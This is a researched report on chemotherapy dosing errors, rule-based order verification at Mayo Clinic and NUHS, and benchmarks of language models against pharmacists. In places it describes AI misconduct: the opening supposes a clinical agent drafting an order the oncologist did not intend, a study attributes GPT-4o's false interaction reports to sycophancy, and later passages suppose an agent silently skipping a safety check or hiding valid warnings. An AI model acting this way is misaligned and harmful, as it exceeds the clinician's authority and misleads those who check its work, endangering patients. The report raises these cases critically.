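Agents are more likely to act beyond a request as suppliers give them more to do. Oracle (2026), a supplier of electronic records, announced in February that its clinical agent can listen to an appointment and draft orders for tests, scans and prescriptions. An oncologist might think aloud and tell our patient "we may have to try a different drug". If the agent then drafted an order for one, it would have gone further than the oncologist intended, and the oncologist would have to notice the draft to reject it.

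### Daily dose and total dose at Dana-Farber

Chemotherapy errors that people made before language models existed show which of these failures injure patients. The best known happened in November 1994 at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, during a trial of high-dose cyclophosphamide for breast cancer. The Cancer Letter's *P-32 Ingestion At NCI Attracts Attention* (1995), which also covers the institute's findings, gives the planned dose as 1,000 mg/m² a day for four days, or 4,000 mg/m² in total. A doctor in specialist training ordered that total on each of the four days for two patients. One patient, the Boston Globe health columnist Betsy Lehman, died on 3 December, and the other suffered severe heart damage.

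The same pharmacist filled both orders, another pharmacist reviewed each one, and seven nurses helped give the drugs. Some of the pharmacists and nurses thought the doses looked high but did not speak up, because cancer trials often test higher doses than usual. Others' silence may also have reassured them. Crane's *Who caused this tragic medication mistake?* describes evidence that staff assumed colleagues had already confirmed the dose. The hospital's initial investigation called the protocol's summary "confusing and incorrect", so a reviewer who checked the order against that summary could have misread it the same way the doctor did.

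The doctor had also ordered four times the planned amount of mesna, which protects the bladder from cyclophosphamide. The two doses were therefore in proportion, and checking one against the other would have found nothing wrong. A comparison with the earlier cycles would have shown the error, because both patients had already received cyclophosphamide at the planned 1,000 mg/m² a day.

Nobody noticed the overdoses until 8 February 1995, when a data manager found them during a routine review of trial data. The patients' symptoms had looked like the known side effects of high-dose treatment. Before that discovery, the hospital's committees had reviewed the trial and let it reopen with lower doses. According to Crane, Dana-Farber later argued in court papers that the trial's leader had not checked the dosing records before filing three reports that the patients had received the correct dose.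 She sued the hospital, accusing it of making her a scapegoat. Whoever was to blame, an agent could make the same kind of mistake by reporting the planned dose as the dose the patient received.

Fixed-rule software is well suited to catching this overdose because it only has to multiply the daily dose by the number of days and compare the result with the planned total. Dana-Farber soon introduced software to block possible high-dose errors, according to Oncology News International's *Dana-Farber Institutes New Drug Ordering Rules*, and later built an electronic ordering system for chemotherapy. In *Organizational Change in the Face of Highly Public Errors* (2005), two of its leaders, Conway and Weingart, reported no deaths or serious injuries from chemotherapy errors in more than 800,000 doses over eight years. That figure comes from the hospital's own incident reports, and the hospital had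 also tightened supervision and training, so the result can't be attributed to the software alone. Someone also has to enter the planned total into the software, and that person can misread an ambiguous protocol too.

### Other chemotherapy errors, and who stopped them

Sweden's national reporting systems contain several errors similar to our carboplatin example. Fyhr and Akselsson (2012), in *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, reviewed 60 reported errors with injected or infused chemotherapy between 1996 and 2008. On two occasions staff misinterpreted the Calvert formula, and three patients received too much carboplatin. In two other cases a doctor replaced cisplatin with carboplatin because of side effects but kept cisplatin's schedule, so the patient was due to receive carboplatin for three or five days instead of one. An agent could also carry over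 part of an old plan if it read the new order alongside it.

One cisplatin prescription listed a dose of 190 mg and a volume of 380 mL. The pharmacy prepared 380 mg, and the patient became deaf. Another patient received 330 mg of etoposide three times a day instead of 110 mg three times a day. A nurse became suspicious and the patient did not receive the third day's treatment, but two days of overdoses had already caused anaemia and a two-week hospital stay.

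The 25 errors that began with a doctor's prescription or its transcription all reached patients, and they accounted for all six deaths. Of the 25 that began in a pharmacy, nurses stopped eight before the infusion. They caught five by comparing the label with the prescription, two because the liquid was the wrong colour and one because it contained particles. An agent that reads only the chart can compare a label with an order, but it cannot check the liquid for colour or particles.

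The Swedish figures probably make prescribing errors look harder to stop than they are, as Fyhr and Akselsson acknowledge, because hospitals seldom reported the ones they caught in time. Oncology News International describes a study of all kinds of drugs at two Boston hospitals, where staff, mostly nurses, intercepted about half of doctors' errors. But *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, a study from Mexico, reports that 269 of 1,762 chemotherapy orders had the wrong dose, and that 255 of those errors (94.8%) were not caught and carried on through the medication system. Of the three studies, this is the best for judging how often an early error persists, because it covers a whole set of orders, not just incidents that someone chose to report.

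They also found more underdoses (152) than overdoses (117). The Swedish reports included at most two doses that were too low, probably because a patient who gets too little chemotherapy has no sudden reaction that would alert anyone. If our patient's creatinine had fallen from 1.6 to 0.8 instead of rising, an agent that used the old result would have given her 38% too little, and her cancer might have just seemed to respond poorly to treatment.

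A heavier workload can also contribute to errors. One Swedish pharmacy increased its output by 35% when it took over another unit's preparations, and it reported five errors in little more than a month. The authorities criticised the decision to transfer the work without a risk analysis. A clinic that uses the time an agent saves to book more patients would put similar pressure on the people who still have to check the drugs.

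### Recording the infusion

The nurse's record of the infusion can mislead the next clinician even when the nurse gave the treatment correctly. Suppose our patient's oncologist reduces the dose, and the nurse starts the 30-minute carboplatin infusion at 11:10. At 11:18 the patient begins to itch and flush, and the nurse stops the pump. If the nurse charts the start time at the end of the shift and enters 10:40, the reaction appears to have begun 38 minutes in, after the bag should have been empty. The oncologist may then blame another drug and order carboplatin again as usual. That could be dangerous, because allergic reactions to carboplatin tend to appear after several cycles and can be severe.

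A wrong rate can do similar harm. If the nurse restarts the drug at 15 mL an hour but the chart lists 50, another nurse may start the next infusion at more than three times the rate the patient tolerated. Comparing the pump's log with the chart would reveal both mistakes. In one of Fyhr and Akselsson's cases, a portable pump that should have delivered doxorubicin over 48 hours emptied in one hour. Staff found out only because the infusion finished so quickly, and a chart completed from the order would have shown 48 hours.

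Voice charting could prevent some of these mistakes, because nurses can record events as they happen. In 2026 Oracle extended its clinical agent to nurses in the United States. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* reports that nurses can search the record by voice, read AI summaries of a patient's history and dictate entries into structured fields at the bedside. At launch the tool was available only for hospital inpatients, so an outpatient infusion clinic could not use it. An executive at BayCare Health System, an early customer, said it could reduce charting after shifts.

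Neither Oracle nor BayCare gave TechTarget any figures for how often the tool records a wrong time, rate or drug. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse in a room full of pump alarms, and the wrong number can look plausible in its field. If the agent then summarises the chart for the next nurse, it will repeat the error, and a link to the source will lead to an entry with the same wrong number.

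## Checking orders with fixed rules and with language models: Mayo Clinic and Singapore

Hospitals can relieve pharmacists of some routine order checking without using a language model. Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system, wrote fixed rules that separate routine medication orders from those a pharmacist should read. Singapore's National University Health System (NUHS) is building AI tools that read the patient's record and recommend what to do with an order. Mayo has published detailed counts, while NUHS has published little beyond percentages, so Mayo's rules are much easier to evaluate.

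### Mayo Clinic's ten drugs

US pharmacists have to approve orders for laxatives as well as for dangerous drugs. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system* (2024) that pharmacists could put some of that review time to better use. Six Mayo pharmacists chose ten of the 20 drugs that Mayo's hospitals verify most often. Most were everyday medicines such as acetaminophen, laxatives and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. To find the limits of the method, they also included some riskier drugs, such as potassium chloride, too much of which can stop the heart.

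For each drug, the team wrote conditions for the dose, route, frequency and dosage form, and for allergies, laboratory results, duplicate drugs and interactions. The rules also set aside patients whose age or weight put them at higher risk. An order passes only if it meets every condition. A pharmacist has to read any order that fails, though it may still be good. Mayo plans to let orders that pass go straight to dispensing in the future.

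Mayo tested the rules in silent mode, which means running a system on live cases while hiding its output from the staff who treat the patients. The record system applied the rules in the background while pharmacists verified every order as usual. A separate database query worked out each result again, and the team fixed the inconsistencies this revealed. Between 5 and 10 April 2022, the test covered 13,404 orders for adult inpatients:

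| | Pharmacist verified the order | Order changed or stopped at review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules passed it | 7,388 | 105 | 7,493 |
| Rules failed it | 5,745 | 166 | 5,911 |
| Total | 13,133 | 271 | 13,404 |

If Mayo had switched the rules on, its pharmacists would have had 5,911 of these orders to read instead of 13,404. But 105 orders that pharmacists did not approve as written would have gone straight to dispensing. That is 1.4% of the orders that passed the rules. The rate was 2.8% among orders that failed and 2.0% overall. Ojha and colleagues call the system's discrimination good, but it looks modest on these totals, since an order that failed was only twice as likely to need a change as one that passed.

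The 105 orders look less worrying when examined individually. The team read the patients' charts and found 51 scheduling changes, such as moving a stomach medicine to before meals. In 19 cases there were two copies of an order, and the rules kept one while the pharmacist kept the other. Others involved a prescriber who cancelled the order, a different dispensing cabinet or a different form of the same drug. That leaves at most 18 orders, about one in 400 of those that passed, with a more clinical change: six lower doses of acetaminophen, one higher dose of another drug, five questions about a laboratory result, five cancellations without a recorded reason, and one drug the patient was not taking. The team found no significant safety concern among them. However, it did not classify the 166 orders that failed, so we don't know how many serious problems the rules caught.

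The results also differed a lot between drugs. The rules did not pass 30 of the 31 potassium chloride orders that pharmacists or prescribers changed or stopped, but they were so strict that they passed only 29% of all potassium orders. They passed 83% of orders for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. A hospital could reasonably start with drugs like naloxone and leave potassium to pharmacists, because strict rules for a risky drug save little work.

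A harder problem is that the study treated the pharmacists' decisions as correct. The median review took 10 seconds, and a quarter of the orders passed in four seconds or less. A pharmacist can't check the dose, allergies, latest blood results and other drugs in four seconds without having already read the chart for another order. If the rules and a hurried pharmacist both passed a bad order, the study counted it as a success. The team did not re-read the 7,388 orders that both had passed.

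Ojha and colleagues estimate that automatic release would free 28.7 pharmacist hours a week. The estimate excludes the work of keeping the rules up to date, which they consider the hardest part of running such a system. Building the rules was quicker, at one to three hours per drug.

Despite its limits, the study is a useful precedent for testing any software that might one day release orders. The team defined an acceptable order in advance, compared the rules with pharmacists on the same live orders, and reviewed the chart for every order on which the rules were more lenient. Even with these checks, the software released no orders. An agent should have to pass at least the same checks, and probably more, because it may treat the same facts differently from one month to the next, while a fixed rule changes only when someone edits it. Five days of orders are also too few to reliably reveal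 rare harm. If one passed order in 50,000 would kill a patient, a test with 7,493 passed orders would most likely miss it.

### Orders that already skip the pharmacist

Many US hospitals let software approve some orders, although the Joint Commission rejects the practice as a blanket policy. *A 'catch-22' in hospital drug autoverification*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites figures from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP): the share of hospitals that reported using an automatic verification tool rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023. These figures count any hospital that uses such a tool for at least some drugs, so they don't show that three-quarters of hospitals release routine ward orders this way.

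An ASHP working group, which heard case studies from Mayo and Advocate Health, describes a "catch-22" in which regulators want evidence before they accept wider use, but hospitals cannot gather that evidence until they use the tools. Mayo's study shows that hospitals can gather some of it earlier. In silent mode, they can measure how often the software and pharmacists disagree before it releases any orders, but not how it affects patients or pharmacists' attention once it does.

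In *Impact of IV Electrolyte Autoverification Compared to Pharmacist Verification*, a small comparison, Gadson, Onyeji and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 orders for intravenous electrolytes from the emergency departments of Wellstar Health System in Georgia. Software had approved some of the orders and pharmacists had approved the rest. They found no clinically significant ordering errors in either group. Automatic approval saved a median of three minutes, but patients waited 40 minutes for the drug either way, so the benefit was a lighter workload for pharmacists.

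The reported percentages are consistent with two groups of 75 orders. With so few orders, a group with a true error rate of 4% would still show no errors about one time in 20. The review also included only drugs that patients actually received. Any dangerous order that a pharmacist cancelled would have been left out, which makes pharmacists look less useful than they are. Pharmacists did document an intervention on 2.7% of the orders they checked.

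These tools apply conditions that people wrote in advance. Collins, writing for the American Pharmacists Association, describes AI-assisted automatic verification as still in the pilot stage and quotes ASHP's Gina Luchen as saying that AI is "not to be trusted blindly".

### Singapore's four tools

NUHS is one of Singapore's three public healthcare clusters, and its pharmacies support about 1.2 million residents. On 28 July, NUHS (2026) announced a platform with four AI tools. Two of them help with medication reconciliation, in which a pharmacist compares a patient's medicine lists when the patient enters or leaves hospital.

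| Tool | What it does | Accuracy NUHS reports | What a miss could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission MedRecon | Compares medicine lists on arrival and flags changes | 88.0% | The patient goes without a regular medicine |
| Discharge MedRecon | Does the same when the patient leaves | 90.5% | The patient goes home with a drug the doctor had stopped |
| MedTriage | Picks out patients who need counselling | 100% | The patient collects a new drug without advice |
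| MedVerify | Checks orders for dose, contraindications and interactions | About 95% | A dangerous order reaches the pharmacist without a flag |

MedVerify is the tool closest to Mayo's rules. An article of 4 August (NUHS, 2026) describes a patient at National University Hospital whose doctor had prescribed metoclopramide, which treats nausea, and olanzapine, an antipsychotic. The two drugs can cause movement disorders when taken together. MedVerify flagged the order for a pharmacist. GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare cluster built four pharmacy AI tools in nine months* reports that the tool recommended rejecting the order and that the pharmacist agreed.

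This example shows how the tool fits into the work, but it gives little evidence of what a language model adds. The interaction between metoclopramide and antipsychotics is well known, and a simple rule that compares two drug names would catch it. A model would be more useful than such a rule if it found a reason for concern in the notes, such as a tremor that a nurse had described but nobody had entered in a structured field.

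MedVerify's accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. NUHS has not said how many orders it tested, how many of them were dangerous, or who decided the right answers. At Mayo, software that approved every order would have matched the outcome of review on 98% of orders, while Mayo's cautious rules matched it on only 56%. By this measure, approving everything would score higher than both Mayo's rules and MedVerify. To compare tools, a hospital needs separate counts of the dangerous orders each one missed and the good orders it flagged.

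The testing is also at an early stage. NUHS reports that it has completed the first phase of validation for the platform, but describes MedVerify's result as coming from "pre-validation" testing. GovInsider reports that all four tools were proofs of concept at launch and that only MedTriage had funding, with deployment planned for 2027. NUHS plans to introduce the tools gradually from the end of 2027. The work moved quickly because NUHS had already spent five years building a platform that combines live data from its separate systems. A core team of 26 pharmacists and interns from four hospitals set the requirements, which should make the tools more useful than if an IT department had designed them alone.

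### The 850 hours and the rule that pharmacists decide

NUHS pharmacists spend over 350 hours a week on reconciliation, 190 on triage and counselling for simple prescriptions, and about 310 on verifying inpatient orders, for a total of about 850 hours. NUHS says the platform could eventually save "up to 850" hours a week, which is all the time pharmacists now spend on these tasks.

NUHS also states that every output is a recommendation and that pharmacists make the final clinical decision. The two statements can't both be fully true, because the 310 hours can fall to zero only if pharmacists stop reading the orders. NUHS's estimate for its first phase is more plausible. It expects MedTriage to save up to 94 hours a week, about half the time that triage and simple counselling take now.

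The rule that pharmacists decide also protects patients less in MedTriage than in MedVerify. In MedVerify, a pharmacist can overrule a bad recommendation about an order on the screen. But MedTriage helps determine which patients see a pharmacist, since simple cases may go to home delivery or a medication locker. If it wrongly sorts a patient into that group, the patient may never speak to a pharmacist who could notice the mistake. GovInsider reports that pharmacists can still contact patients who choose delivery and need guidance, but someone has to notice the need first.

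### A model that reads and a database that supplies the limits

Hospitals can combine rules and models by having a language model read the free text and pass the facts it finds to a drug database that pharmacists maintain. The database returns dose limits and interactions, and the software shows these to the pharmacist next to the facts it used.

For the vancomycin patient, whose allergy list is empty, the model might find an old letter saying that she flushed and itched during an earlier infusion. It would pass the reaction, her weight and her creatinine to the database. The database, rather than the model, would then supply the dose range for those values and the relevant warning.

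First Databank (FDB), a US company that sells drug information to hospitals and software makers, is building products along these lines. In a press release of 2 March, FDB (2026) previewed VerifyAssist, an assistant for hospital pharmacists. For each order, it is meant to show the most important checks for that drug beside the patient's current data, such as age and relevant laboratory results. The checks might include a heart tracing for ondansetron or a creatinine level for vancomycin. FDB claims that verification can take 30% to 40% of a hospital pharmacist's time, and that VerifyAssist reduces chart searches and helps pharmacists spot orders that need a closer look. The company gives no error rates or hospital results for VerifyAssist, and does not say whether it reads free-text notes.

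Another FDB product, MedProof MCP, is closer to the full mixed design. It gives other companies' agents a standard connection to FDB's drug data, so an agent can look up an interaction instead of relying on what its model learned in training. FDB reports growing use in pilots, but the one customer it quotes says it uses the connection for prototypes.

### Which errors the rules remove, and which remain

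A database returns the dose limit that someone entered, whereas a language model answering from memory may invent one that looks plausible but is wrong. Using a fixed rule to check the order against that limit also removes variation between runs at this step, because the rule gives the same result for the same facts. A model may judge the same order differently from one run to the next. If a hospital finds a mistake in a rule, it can correct the rule and confirm that the correction works. If the limit in the database is out of date, the software will be wrong every time it applies that limit.

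The rule also depends on the facts it receives. Suppose a hospital flags any single vancomycin dose above 25 mg per kilogram. If the model gives the database a 154-pound patient's weight as 154 kilograms, the limit rises from 1,750 mg to 3,850 mg, and a 2-gram order passes even though the database applied the rule correctly. A pharmacist may be less likely to question a dose marked "within limits" by a trusted source than one approved by a chatbot. A correct rule would also miss an outdated creatinine result, as in the carboplatin example.

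Mayo's rules had a milder form of this problem. Ondansetron can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the ondansetron rule checked for an abnormal QTc, a measurement from a heart tracing, within the previous seven days, but some pharmacists used results from months earlier. In two cases, the rule also missed a QTc result that nobody had confirmed yet. Ojha and colleagues would like hospitals to agree on minimum standards for such choices, because the evidence doesn't settle how old a tracing may be.

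A rule can also fail because it never runs. Mayo's team attached its rules to ten background alerts in the record system, so nobody had to request a check. But an agent that chooses its own tools may treat an order as simple and not query the database, and the pharmacist may not be able to tell from its summary. A hospital can prevent this by having the ordering software run the check on every order, whatever the agent does, and show the pharmacist when the check ran and which values it used.

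### Why clinicians ignore so many warnings

People who favour language models argue that fixed rules give clinicians too many pointless warnings because the rules can't account for anything nobody has coded. They have good evidence for this. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts in one system were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. Warnings about duplicate prescriptions were relevant most often. An alert may be correct that two drugs interact, but irrelevant because the patient stopped taking one of them yesterday.

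Some rules trigger alerts at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt, meant for reviewing the home medicines of newly admitted patients, that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

Clinicians respond by overriding warnings (dismissing them and carrying on). *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates can exceed 90%, and warns that overriding can become a habit, known as alert fatigue, that makes clinicians miss the alerts that matter. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives a range of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, but that range is second-hand and may not describe current systems.

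More specific warnings can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate among inpatient prescribers was 14%.

The same data suggest that clinicians often override alerts out of judgement, not just fatigue. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before, but only about 4% of the alerts for other patients. They probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. That reasoning may be wrong for a drug that can cause bleeding after months of use, but a rule could take it into account.

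Hospitals can also vary how hard an alert is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a Chinese hospital where a reminder only informs the doctor, while a warning requires the doctor to change the prescription or write down a reason. Alerts at a third level are mandatory.

*Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes another option, in which a pharmacist separates the rules' true alerts from the false ones before an order reaches the nurses. Pharmacists can also request changes to rules that clinical departments find unsuitable, so the false alerts help to improve the rules.

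Fixed rules cause the most alert fatigue when they interrupt someone, and much less when they decide which orders can skip a step, as Mayo's would. About 97% of the orders that failed Mayo's rules were fine in the pharmacist's view. A pop-up for each would be intolerable, but a failed order would only stay in the queue where every order already is. The drawback is that wrongly passing an order releases a drug, whereas a needless pop-up wastes a few seconds.

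A language model could reduce the interruptions by reading the chart and hiding the warnings that do not apply. The hospital might then see fewer warnings and wrongly conclude that care had become safer. *When Silence Signals Safety* cautions against this because the number of alerts measures how the software behaves, not what happens to patients. For example, a model might hide the warning about metoclopramide and olanzapine because a note says that the patient "stopped it last week", when the note refers to a sleeping pill. The pharmacist would then see the order without the warning. A safer approach would be for the model to add the note to the warning, with a link, and let the pharmacist decide whether to dismiss the warning.

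## Language models against pharmacists in prescription review tests

The best language models now outscore pharmacists on some written tests of prescription review. But in most of these tests, the question includes the facts the model needs, and prescribing errors are far more common than in ordinary hospital orders. The scores are therefore better evidence of what models know about drugs than of how well they would check orders on a ward.

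### A two-hour exam for 27 pharmacists

In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a test called RxBench from eight textbooks used to train clinical pharmacists in China. It covers 14 types of prescription error, such as wrong doses, duplicate drugs, interactions and unsuitable diluents. In 1,380 questions, the candidate chooses from five options. Another 879 describe a patient and a prescription, and the candidate writes a short review.

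Eighteen models, most of them from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, were tested on every question. For comparison, 27 pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question version in two hours, without reference books. They had an average of 72 seconds per question, including the written reviews.

| Question type | Questions | Best model | Principal pharmacists | Lowest-ranked pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
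| One right option | 51 | 94.1% (Grok-4) | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Several right options | 10 | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| Written review (score from 0 to 1) | 39 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.322 | 0.245 |

Grok-4 answered 48 of the 51 single-answer questions correctly, while the principal pharmacists averaged 46. Yang and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but a two-question gap could easily reverse on a different set of 51 questions. The weakest model, Baichuan2, scored 58.8%, well below every group of pharmacists.

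The gap looks very large on the questions with several right options, partly because there were only ten of them and an answer counted as right only if every letter matched. If the answer is A, C and D, a pharmacist who chooses A and C gets no credit. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of chosen options that are right with the share of right options chosen, so that answer scores 0.8. The pharmacists' F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.77, so they usually found most of the right options. The best models still scored higher, at over 0.94. However, on the full set of 230 such questions, no model got more than 63.9% entirely right, so the ten in the exam may have made the models look better than they are.

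The written reviews are the closest to order verification, because the candidate has to identify the type of error and propose a correction. Yang and colleagues scored them as

total = 0.4 × error type + 0.6 × proposed correction,

and gave zero for the whole answer if the error type was wrong. Even the best model averaged less than half the available score, but a low score doesn't always mean a dangerous review. Suppose the prescription is the usual vancomycin dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. By the definitions in RxBench, this could be an "inappropriate dosing regimen" or an "unsuitable patient population", since the second type includes patients with significant kidney impairment. A pharmacist who chose the type missing from the answer key would score zero, even with exactly the right correction. The models' instructions included all 14 definitions. Yang and colleagues don't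 say whether the pharmacists had them too, and without them the pharmacists would have been at a disadvantage.

Pharmacists' scores can differ greatly from one test to another. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Huang and colleagues in which pharmacists averaged 9.90 on prescription review and ChatGPT averaged 5.23. Models have improved since then, but pharmacists are unlikely to have become worse at reviewing prescriptions.

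In RxBench, Yang and colleagues found no significant differences in performance between pharmacists of different ranks on the single-option questions. They suggest that senior pharmacists may reason more cautiously than a standardised exam rewards. They also note that clinical pharmacists specialise, whereas the exam covered topics ranging from pregnancy to heart disease. Both explanations are plausible, and both mean that the exam undervalues some of what experienced pharmacists offer a hospital.

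Yang and colleagues then trained a mid-ranking model, Qwen3-32B, on about 2,500 further cases. Its score on the written reviews rose by nearly 30%, and it finished ahead of all 18 original models. This suggests a hospital might not need the largest model. But the training and test questions came from the same kind of textbook, so the model may partly have learned how those textbooks phrase their answers. The researchers caution that textbook cases may miss the variety of real practice, and they want prospective trials before anyone relies on the models.

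### GPT-4o, with and without a web search

An older model did much worse on simpler tasks. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. They first asked it to list every form in which each of 290 drugs is sold in the United States. It gave a complete and correct list for 138 drugs (47.6%). Across all 290, it left out 358 real products and made up 330.

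GPT-4o then had to write a typical order for each of 38 drugs. Two pharmacists found that 25 of the orders (65.8%) had no drug or abbreviation errors. Six had a drug error, such as ordering hydralazine, a blood pressure medicine, twice a day instead of three or four times. Eight had an abbreviation problem, and one of these also had a drug error. In one case, the model made up the abbreviation "QIDAC", which would mean four times a day with meals. About 84% of the orders had no drug error, but even those were only plausible, because the test included no patients to judge them against.

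For the third task, Henry and colleagues used 83 lists of three to six drugs. According to a commercial interaction checker, 59 lists contained one interacting pair and 24 contained none. GPT-4o had to name the pair or answer "No interaction". It answered each list five times without web search and five times with a single search. On average, 54.7% of its answers were correct without the search and 69.2% with it.

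GPT-4o did worse with web search on the 24 lists without an interaction. Without search, it was right on all five attempts for 15 of these lists, compared with only two with search. Henry and colleagues suggest that the cause may be sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. The search results may also have contributed, since a search for almost any two common drugs will find a page that mentions a possible interaction. The version of GPT-4o with search was also a separate model, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

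*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* found a similar weakness in a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. When every list of three drugs contained an interaction, the model found it 86.6% of the time, but this test didn't check whether the model could recognize when there was no interaction. When it had to decide whether two drugs interacted, its accuracy fell to 61.0%. It missed more than half of the real interactions, and about a third of those it reported were wrong.

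The poor GPT-4o results are consistent with RxBench, where GPT-4o scored 0.230 on the written reviews, slightly below the lowest-ranked pharmacists and far below Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better on every test described here. A hospital still needs results for the model it plans to use, because models tested at the same time can differ as much as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

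### Errors inserted into cancer patients' summaries

Models did best at finding mistakes in documents. Peter May and colleagues inserted errors into simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or an inconsistent laboratory value. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors, OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, and cancer specialists found an average of 47.8%.

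The specialists' low score is plausible. A model can compare every number in a long summary with every other number, whereas a doctor mostly reads to understand what happened to the patient and can easily miss an error planted in the middle of a familiar case history.

Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found only 35.6% of the errors. Some hospitals prefer local models because patient data stay on site. On this evidence, a local model could be worse at checking summaries than the hospital's own specialists.

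Models can also find mistakes that nobody planted. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers used Gemini and GPT models to check 28 recently updated guidelines from Onkopedia, a collection of cancer guidelines. The models found inconsistencies in the content of most, including errors in the formula for a leukaemia risk score that could have led a doctor to treat a high-risk patient as low-risk. The researchers concluded that models could not yet update the guidelines well enough on their own. A hospital might therefore get more from a model that checks a pharmacist's work than from one that writes the first version.

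These results support using models to find contradictions, but some dangerous errors don't contradict anything in the document. For example, a model that checked only a summary with Wednesday's creatinine would not catch the carboplatin overdose.

### How many flags would be right

Targeted Oncology reports that false alarms remain a concern but gives no rate for them. A hospital needs to know both a checker's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty orders it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good orders it lets pass without a false alarm.

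Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 orders are faulty, and a checker has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 18 of the faulty orders and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 good orders, or 98. So 18 of its 116 flags are correct, about one in six.

A fault rate of 2% is reasonable for this example because Mayo's pharmacists and prescribers changed or stopped about that share of orders. But many of those changes were minor. If only 2 orders in 1,000 were dangerous, the same checker would still raise about 100 false alarms, and about one flag in 56 would be for a dangerous order.

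Now give the checker a test set of 1,000 orders in which half are faulty. It catches 450 and raises 50 false alarms, so nine flags in ten are right. The checker is exactly the same, but the test set contains far fewer good orders for it to flag by mistake. If *p* is the share of orders that are faulty, then

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

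If 2% of orders are faulty and the checker catches 90% of them, it would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half of its flags to be right. A small test can't establish that, because chance alone could produce the difference between a checker with 98% specificity, which would raise about two false alarms in 100 correct orders, and one with 95%, which would raise about five. RxBench doesn't help much either, because Yang and colleagues give no separate score for prescriptions without errors.

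The mix of drug lists in the GPT-4o interaction test could mislead a buyer. Seven in ten lists contained an interaction. With web search, GPT-4o got 45 of the 83 lists right on all five attempts, compared with 33 without it. If only one list in ten contained an interaction, and the success rates on each kind of list stayed the same, GPT-4o would get about 59% of lists right without search and only 15% with it. Search improves the total only if more than about 56% of lists contain an interaction. Patients on many drugs often have one, so the true share in a hospital could be well above one in ten, but the hospital would have to measure it before deciding whether to turn search on.

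The false alarms may still be worth the time they take. If a pharmacist needs half a minute to dismiss each one, 98 of them take 49 minutes. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many of the 18 errors the pharmacist would have found anyway. If pharmacists already catch 14 of the 20 faulty orders, and the checker finds the other six at the same rate as the rest, it catches only about five that they would have missed. The false alarms could also add to alert fatigue.

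### When a correct flag has the wrong explanation

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, used real clinical data from Britain's National Health Service instead of textbook cases. Their system identified every patient who had a medication problem (100% sensitivity), with a specificity of 83.1%. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 patients had a problem, the system would correctly flag all 20 and raise about 166 false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for specificity was 72.7% to 90.1%, so the number of false alarms could be from about 97 to 268.

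The system had a sensitivity of 100%, but it correctly identified all the problems and what to do about them in only 46.9% of patients. It could detect that something was wrong and still miss a second problem or recommend the wrong change. Normand and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of leading models.

This kind of mistake may be harder to deal with than a false alarm. Suppose a patient takes a painkiller that is damaging her kidneys, and her blood pressure tablet also needs a lower dose. If the system flags only the tablet, the pharmacist lowers that dose, considers the flag resolved, and may never look at the painkiller. A hospital that counted correctly flagged patients would still record this as a success, because the patient did have a problem.

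### What a written test leaves out

An exam writer has already selected much of the relevant information from the patient's record. Including a creatinine of 2.4 in a question, for example, hints that kidney function matters. On a ward, the pharmacist or the agent has to find that result first. Normand and colleagues came closer to ward conditions than the other studies because they used real patient data, but medication reviews in primary care differ from the checks a hospital pharmacist makes before releasing a dose.

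The RxBench exam also gave pharmacists none of the help they have in a hospital, where they can look up a dose, read the chart or call the prescriber, and may already know the patient. It therefore compared what pharmacists remembered with what models had learned from enormous amounts of text. That is a fair way to measure knowledge, but a fair test of order checking would give both access to the same record and references, on the same live orders, as in Mayo's silent-mode study.

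Most of the questions are also independent, so misjudging one prescription usually doesn't affect the next. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would carry an early error through a chemotherapy chart.

Nor did any model in these studies have to act on its answer. Researchers test that by letting agents work in simulated records.

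## Can automated checkers catch an agent's errors? Two simulated-record experiments

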